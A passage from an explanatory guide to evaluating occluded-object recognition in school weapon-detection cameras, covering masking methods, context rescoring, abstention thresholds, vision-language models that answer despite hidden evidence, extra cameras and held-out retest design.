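1. A program compares each small region of the picture with a store of uncovered reference images and rates how out of place it looks.
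2. It picks a cut-off from the spread of those ratings and paints everything above it mid-grey.
3. It averages the ratings over the whole picture to estimate how much is covered.
4. It passes the masked picture to the version of the classifier trained for roughly that amount of covering.

The last step is included because no single version was best at every level of covering. The researchers trained each version on pictures with up to a set share of their area painted grey (10%, 20% and so on). Each did best when the test pictures were covered about as heavily as its most heavily covered training pictures. A vendor who trains only on pictures of lightly covered guns should therefore not expect the best results on heavily covered ones.

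Averaged over all levels of covering, OASIC was 23.7 points more accurate than a network trained on clear pictures, and 18.5 points more accurate than one trained on pictures with vegetation pasted over them. Masking and choosing between versions both contributed to the improvement. However, OASIC requires storing and maintaining a set of fine-tuned networks, plus an extra model to find the covering.

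Finding the covering is also the weak point. The researchers scored this on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. With 20% of the picture covered, the program scored about 95 for vegetation, smoke and rubble alike. With 80% covered, it scored 67 for vegetation, 76 for smoke and 58 for rubble, so it was unreliable on the pictures where it would have been most useful. All the coverings were cut-outs pasted onto photographs of cars, and real leaves in the same light as the car may be harder to separate from it.

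The method could also cause errors on objects in unusual poses. For each kind of car, the store held a single reference image, chosen for being close to the class average. A pistol seen end-on doesn't look much like a typical picture of a pistol, so the program might treat part of the gun as a covering and paint it grey. Nobody appears to have tested this, though a test on a set of rotated, uncovered objects would take only an afternoon.

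### Using the surroundings

When most of an object is hidden, the place where it stands can help identify it. A red cylinder in a refrigerator is more likely to be a drink than a tin of soup. King and colleagues tried two ways of using this. The first trains a separate detector for each kind of scene, and the second keeps one detector but adjusts its scores. If $P(o\mid \text{box})$ is the detector's score for object $o$ and $P(o\mid \text{scene})$ is how often that object occurs in such scenes in the training data, the new label is

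$$\arg\max_o\ P(o\mid \text{box})\,P(o\mid \text{scene}).$$

| Test | Training pictures | Detector alone | Adjusted scores | One detector per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Clear only | 51.1% | 57.4% | Not tested |
| Groceries | Occluded only | 70.3% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Groceries | Both | 79.2% | 81.1% | Not tested |
| Litter outdoors | Litter pictures | 29.7% | 28.6% | 37.9% |

Separate detectors helped most, but not with every object; on the litter pictures, recall for cans fell from 50% to zero. The adjusted scores helped mainly when the detector had never been trained on occluded items. All the grocery pictures came from one home, so the test scenes were like those in training, and the gains might be smaller in another home.

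The formula is dangerous in a safety monitor, which has to find things where they don't belong. In the grocery data, cartons of soy milk occurred only in the refrigerator. For a carton on the counter, the second factor is zero, so the system can't label it correctly, however clearly visible it is. Similarly, if no training footage shows a gun in a music room, the system can't label a gun there correctly.

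A small non-zero value doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a detector scores a half-hidden object 0.90 for "handgun" and 0.10 for "phone", and that handguns make up 0.1% of the objects in classroom footage and phones 20%. Multiplying each score by the object's frequency gives 0.0009 for "handgun" and 0.02 for "phone", so the answer becomes "phone" by a wide margin.

That may even be the most likely answer, because phones vastly outnumber guns in classrooms. The rule would also prevent some false alarms, such as one over a clarinet outside the music room. But it treats a missed gun and a false alarm as equally bad, which no school would do. It is safer to show the reviewer the surroundings than to have the system use them to cancel an alert automatically. A tester can check for hidden effects of context by staging the same gun, in the same grip and at the same distance, in front of several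 backgrounds.

### Passing doubtful images to a person

A classifier can abstain and pass an image to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. The two numbers that matter are its coverage, which is the share of images it labels itself, and its error rate on those images. The figures below are invented results for 1,000 images.

| Confidence required | Images labelled | Coverage | Wrong labels | Error rate |
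|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 850 | 85% | 34 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 60% | 6 | 1% |

At a threshold of 0.9, a person has to check 400 images, 306 of which the classifier would have labelled correctly. That might be acceptable in a hospital. A school's cameras produce millions of frames a day, so the school can send only a tiny fraction of them to a person.

The whole scheme depends on wrong labels having low confidence, and under occlusion they may not. Most classifiers calculate confidence by comparing the scores of the labels on their list. With two labels, scores of 5 for "phone" and 1 for "handgun" give

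$$\text{confidence in "phone"}=\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^1}\approx 98\%.$$

When a classifier chooses between "phone" and "handgun", its softmax confidence depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 9 and 5 give "phone" 98% confidence, and so do scores of 5 and 1. Covering half of the object could therefore lower both scores by four points and leave the confidence at 98%, even if the picture no longer contains enough evidence to decide. If the classifier labels half-hidden pistols "phone" with 98% confidence, a threshold of 0.9 accepts all of those errors. A threshold of 0.99 would send them to people for review, along with many correct labels.

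The problem is worse for a gun detector, because nobody reviews its "no gun" answers. Before relying on abstention, the tester should look at the confidence of the wrong answers in each slice, especially the misses. An estimate of how much of the object is hidden, like the one in OASIC, might be a better trigger for review than confidence, though this still needs testing.

Vision-language models can say that they can't tell, and *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers built 240 indoor scenes on a computer and placed furniture between the camera and a chosen object. They then asked eight models multiple-choice questions about the object's position, distance and size. "Cannot determine" was one of the options, and it was the right answer when less than 5% of the object was visible. The table gives results for five of the models.

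| Model | Correct when the question could be answered | Declined when the evidence was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Random guessing | 32.3% | 23.3% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 declined to answer less often than random guessing would have. Yet the models generally did well when asked directly whether the object was visible. They could detect the obstruction but still answered as if it weren't there. GPT-4o declined most often, but it did worst on the questions it could have answered.

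When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to consider first whether the object was visible, it declined 30.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 8.4%, but its accuracy on the others fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Fine-tuning a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved both figures. The questions were about objects' locations rather than their identities, and newer models may behave differently. A tester can run the same check on a product by including fully hidden objects and counting how often the product names one anyway.

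### Moving and adding cameras

If people also do poorly on the same images, the school needs better ones. The cheapest way to get them is to remove whatever blocks the camera's view, such as a poster, a plant or an open door. Moving the camera closer or lower can also help.

A second camera is particularly useful when the first sees a pistol end-on. Suppose two cameras at gun height view the same spot at right angles to each other. If a pistol of length $L$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the first camera's image plane, it appears $L\cos\theta$ long in one picture and $L\sin\theta$ in the other. The larger of these is at least $L/\sqrt{2}$, so a 20 cm pistol appears at least 14 cm long in at least one picture.

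Zhang and colleagues found some indirect evidence that a new view helps more than extra information about the old one. They asked a model which of two objects was really larger, using pictures in which the smaller one looked larger because it was closer. The model was right 25% of the time. Adding a depth map, which shows how far away things are, raised that to 33%, while adding a picture from a better position raised it to 51%. Comparing sizes isn't the same as recognising a gun, but the results are relevant because a vendor might offer to sell either depth maps or extra cameras.

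The benefit of a second camera is easy to overestimate. In the earlier invented example, the software missed 48% of pistols with the grip covered when it saw them end-on and 12% when it saw them side-on. If one camera had each view and they failed independently, both would miss about 6% of the pistols. But the same hand, sleeve and poor light can spoil both views, so the true figure is probably higher, and only a staged trial with both cameras running can measure it. Each added camera also brings more false alarms and another licence fee. Moving a camera may leave a gap in coverage elsewhere, so somebody has to repeat the walk with the bright card afterwards.

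### Why the old test no longer counts

Running the same test again after a repair shows whether the known failures are gone, but no longer shows how well the system will do on guns, grips and rooms that weren't in its training or test images.

Engineers fix the failures they can see. If the software missed a black pistol behind a blue rucksack in the test, they may add pictures of black pistols and blue rucksacks to the training data. The software then passes the test, but it may still miss a silver pistol behind a red rucksack.

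The other reason is luck, which matters even if nobody looks at the pictures. Suppose a vendor prepares 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 20%, and tests them all on the same 100 trials. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best version will miss only about 12 or 13 by chance. The vendor will choose that version and report its score, although it is no better than the other 19.

Published benchmarks can also include objects that a model was trained on. On ImageNet-V+, the transformer that Ruan and colleagues had trained on difficult views scored 75.5%, while the best of the 40 other models they tested scored 29.4%. ImageNet-V+ shows 1,000 3D models from 100 classes. These appear to be the same 1,000 that Ruan and colleagues used, and if so, their transformer had already trained on 900 of them. Their results on held-out objects are a fairer measure.

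The remedy is to set material aside before the first test and not show it to the vendor. A tester with ten replica guns might divide the material like this.

| | First test and repairs | Kept for the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Seven replicas, with some phones and umbrellas | Three other replicas, with different phones and umbrellas |
| Occluders | Bare hand, plain sleeve, rucksack | Gloved hand, patterned sleeve, folder |
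| Angles from side-on | 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees | 15, 45, 75 and 90 degrees |
| Places | Main entrance, one corridor | Side entrance, canteen |

End-on views, at 90 degrees, are in both columns because they are too important to leave out of either test, but the retest shows them with new guns in new places. A school testing only for itself can hold out rooms instead of whole sites, because the software will run only in its own buildings.

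The old test, including the slices that passed the first time, is still worth running as a separate check that nothing has got worse. It would show FoCAL's losses on upright pictures, for example. But its results shouldn't count towards the pass mark.

A retest also loses its value once somebody uses it to guide another repair. It helps to tell the vendor only which slices failed, and by how much, and to hold back the footage. Even then, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A system that misses exactly 5% of guns has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. If the vendor gets five attempts, each with fresh trials, the chance that at least one succeeds is

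$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

Requiring 90 trials without a miss at each attempt brings that back to about 5%. The contract should therefore state how many attempts the vendor gets, and the tester should have enough unused guns, coverings and places for every attempt.
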